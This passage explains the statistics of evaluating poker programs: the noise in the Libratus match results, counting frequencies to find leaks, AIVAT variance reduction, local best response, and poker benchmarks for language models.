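14,000 × √(1/49,240 + 1/70,760) ≈ 82 mbb/hand.

Libratus's win rate improved by only about 1.1 standard errors in the second period. If neither side's play had changed, luck alone would have produced a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 27% of the time. The 95% range for the true change runs from a drop of 70 mbb/hand to a gain of about 250.

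The match was too short to measure the effect of the repairs from the score. If Libratus's true advantage had grown by 92 mbb/hand, a comparison of this size would have reached significance only about one time in five.

Dividing the match after day nine is fairer than dividing it after day six, because the university published the nine-day score before anyone knew how the rest of the match would go. The day-six split makes the change look more convincing. The players were about 50,000 chips behind after roughly 33,000 hands, or 15 mbb/hand, and lost about 197 mbb/hand afterwards. That difference is about two standard errors, which would normally barely count as significant. But day six stands out only because the players did so badly afterwards, and searching 20 days of results for the sharpest turning point will usually produce one that looks impressive, even if nothing has changed.

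The players reviewed their tactics each evening, and repeated checks like these make it easier to mistake luck for an advantage. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, simulated an evaluator who watches a player's results continuously and stops at the first favourable moment. With an ordinary 95% confidence interval, the evaluator wrongly found an advantage 61% of the time. Checking the running total only once a day is less misleading, but over 20 days with equal numbers of hands it still raises the error rate from 5% to about 25%. The overall result of the Libratus match doesn't have this flaw, because the organisers had fixed the number of hands in advance.

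### What players can measure sooner

A player can judge a tactic by counting how often the program folds. This is much less noisy than counting the chips the tactic wins, because each case is either a fold or not. If a program folds to a certain bet about half the time, 500 cases are enough to estimate its folding frequency to within about 4 percentage points.

The reraise in the earlier example risks 900 chips to win 350, so it makes money with any cards if the program folds more than 72% of the time. If the program actually folds 80% of the time, about 100 reraises are enough to tell that rate from 72%. Each reraise would earn one big blind on average at that rate. Assuming a standard deviation of 14 big blinds, the player would need about 750 reraises to confirm that profit from the chips won and lost alone, and probably more, because reraised pots are larger than average.

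Results are an even worse way to compare two opening raises. If one size truly earns 100 mbb/hand more than another, a player needs to use each about 150,000 times before the margin of error on the difference shrinks to 100 mbb/hand. The professionals found Libratus's weakness against certain opening raises within a week, so they probably found it from how the program responded rather than from their winnings.

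Seeing the program's cards speeds up the search further. If a player sees them for 100 river bets of one size, he can estimate the share of bluffs to within about 9 percentage points. Normally he sees those cards only when he calls, and he loses chips whenever the call is wrong. In 2017, the nightly records let the professionals see cards without calling, which saved them some of those losses.

The 72% threshold comes from simple arithmetic, but most decisions have no such threshold. A player who learns that a program calls 40% of the time in some complicated situation can't tell whether that is a leak without knowing how often it should call.

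In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) built a program that searches for leaks in Leduc hold'em, a six-card game, by counting how often its opponent takes each action and comparing that with the frequency in equilibrium play. The program computes a confidence interval for each of the opponent's frequencies, using a method that stays valid however often it checks the results. It acts on a difference only when the whole interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency.

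Li and Huang's hardest test used opponents that made small errors in many situations instead of one obvious mistake. The main test included 12 such opponents, and a method that waited for proof from chip results before exploiting an opponent never began to exploit any of them. Across all 24 opponents, the counting method earned 6.2 times as much as that method. But in a slightly larger version of Leduc, the counting method also often could not confirm a leak in a short match. Full hold'em has vastly more situations, so each one comes up far less often.

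### How AIVAT removes luck

The DeepStack researchers corrected for luck with a method called AIVAT, short for action-informed value assessment tool. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, describe how it adjusts the result of each hand. At every random event whose probabilities are known, it compares what happened with what could have happened:

adjusted result = actual result + sum of (average estimated value before the event − estimated value after it).

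Suppose a program needs a flush card on the river, which comes 20% of the time. A rough estimate of the hand's value is +8,000 chips if the card comes and −3,000 if it doesn't, for an average of −800. The real averages are +8,500 and −3,200.

| River card | Actual result | Correction | Adjusted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flush card (20%) | +8,500 | −800 − 8,000 = −8,800 | −300 |
| Any other card (80%) | −3,200 | −800 + 3,000 = +2,200 | −1,000 |
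| Average | −860 | 0 | −860 |

The corrections narrow the gap between the two outcomes from 11,700 chips to 700 without changing the average. They cancel out on average even if the estimates are poor, so bad estimates leave more noise but don't favour either side.

AIVAT applies the same correction to the program's own random choices. If a program bluffs with a certain hand a quarter of the time, a bluff that runs into a strong hand is partly bad luck. AIVAT also averages over every hand the program could have held while betting the same way.

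Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on a million hands between copies of a simple program. AIVAT cut the standard deviation from 13 big blinds per hand to 4, so about a tenth as many hands gave the same precision. With DeepStack's better estimates, it cut the standard deviation by 85%, and Moravčík and colleagues could get statistically significant results against individual players in 3,000 hands.

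Researchers now use AIVAT to test language models at poker. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), each model plays 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI. AIVAT reduces the number of hands needed by an amount that clearly depends on who is playing. Provost and colleagues say the reduction is a factor of ten, while *PokerSkill* (2026), a study of language models playing on the same platform, gives a factor of 30. Li and colleagues measured the reduction directly over 71,439 hands from 15 tests and found a median factor of 54.

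AIVAT needs the full strategy of at least one player, including how likely that player was to take each action with each possible hand. Without it, the method can correct only for the cards. In the test by Burch and colleagues, that only lowered the standard deviation from 13 big blinds to about 10.6. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, report a similar gap for Pluribus, a program for six-player poker. The standard error of its results over 10,000 hands was 88 mbb/hand with no correction, 85 when correcting for the cards alone, and 25 when its developers also used its action probabilities.

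Kim and Sandholm also warn that researchers must fix their value estimates before they see the results. By tuning the estimates afterwards, they could make all 14 players in the Pluribus data appear to have won, or all appear to have lost, with overwhelming statistical significance in either case.

The professionals could not have used the full AIVAT method in 2017 because, unlike Libratus's developers, they did not know the program's probabilities. The published margin of 147 mbb/hand was calculated from chips won, without AIVAT. If AIVAT had cut the remaining noise to a third, the standard error of the before-and-after comparison would have fallen from 82 to about 27 mbb/hand, small enough to detect a change of 92. The actual reduction might have been smaller, because the mirrored deals and the all-in rule had already removed some luck. Even a clear change would not have shown whether the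 repairs or the players' exhaustion had caused it.

### What access to the strategy adds

Local best response avoids most of these problems because it looks up the program's probabilities instead of estimating them. It plays many hands only to measure how much its counter-strategy wins.

Lisý and Bowling's local best response method looks for leaks using the probability that a program will fold each possible hand to each bet. With 56 bet sizes to choose from, the method could need about 74,000 of these probabilities for a single decision. Estimating each one from 500 observed cases would take 37 million observations. People need far fewer because they assume that a program plays similar hands in similar ways. But that assumption is least reliable for leaks that depend on small differences between hands, which can arise when a program groups cards together.

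*OpenHoldem* (2020), a paper on testing poker programs, describes another kind of search, which needs less access to the program. This search trains a computer opponent through repeated play against the program being tested. Like a professional, the opponent can learn from the results, but it can play far more hands without tiring.

| | Professionals | Opponent trained by repeated play | Local best response |
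|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the strategy | None, but they may see some of its cards | Only needs to be able to play against it | Needs the probability of every action with every hand |
| Number of trials | 20,000 to 30,000 hands each in the two Pittsburgh matches | As many as computing time allows | Looks up probabilities, then plays hands to measure its winnings |
| Many small errors | Can confirm only the larger ones | Can combine them if training succeeds | Combines them, but looks only one action ahead |
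| A program that changes | Can adjust during play, but old evidence goes out of date | Needs more training | Needs the new strategy |
| Could a person carry out the exploit? | Yes | Only if someone can turn it into simple rules | Generally not, since it tracks up to 1,326 possible hands |

The ability to combine small errors probably matters most. Imagine a program with 200 leaks, each of which comes up once in 200 hands and costs it one big blind. Each leak costs 5 mbb/hand, and together they cost 1,000 mbb/hand. A player testing one leak by results needs about 750 examples of it, or about 150,000 hands. That is more than the four professionals played together in either match. An opponent who already knew all 200 leaks could show a significant profit after about 750 hands.

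People have some advantage over a computed opponent when a program keeps changing. Professionals can notice that a trick has stopped working and try another, while a computed opponent may keep using a strategy designed for the old version. Noticing the change still takes time. If a program's folding rate drops from 80% to 70%, players need about 140 cases before the change and 140 after it to distinguish the drop from luck.

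People may be unable to use the exploits that computed opponents find. Nobody could do local best response's calculations at the table. But some very large leaks can be exploited without such calculations. Schnizlein and colleagues attacked rounded bets with an opponent that ignored its own cards, and a person could have followed the same rules.

### What people can find without access

Human players need nothing from a program's developers except a chance to play it, and they test the complete program under match conditions. They also look for leaks in places a computed opponent may neglect, such as the early betting rounds. Libratus's developers learned from the professionals' attack on its opening raises that a known flaw mattered more than they had thought. For developers preparing for a match, a leak that skilled opponents will find is more urgent than a larger one that nobody can exploit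 at the table.

A person who adapts can also profit from mistakes that a fixed opponent does not exploit. Provost and colleagues distinguish actions that lose chips even against an equilibrium player from reasonable actions that a player takes too often or too rarely. GTO Wizard AI is a strong program that beat Slumbot by 194 mbb/hand over 150,000 hands in 2022, but it does not adjust to its opponents, so results against it reveal only the first kind of mistake.

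Provost and colleagues found a mistake of the second kind in charts of how the models played their starting hands. Against an opening raise, the language model GPT-5.3 reraised with only its very best hands and called with nearly everything else. A human opponent could discover this by counting reraises. Suppose a sound player would reraise 15% of the time and the model does so only 5% of the time. Over 100 opportunities, the model would reraise about 5 times instead of 15, a gap that luck would rarely produce. The opponent could then fold all but the strongest hands whenever the model reraised.
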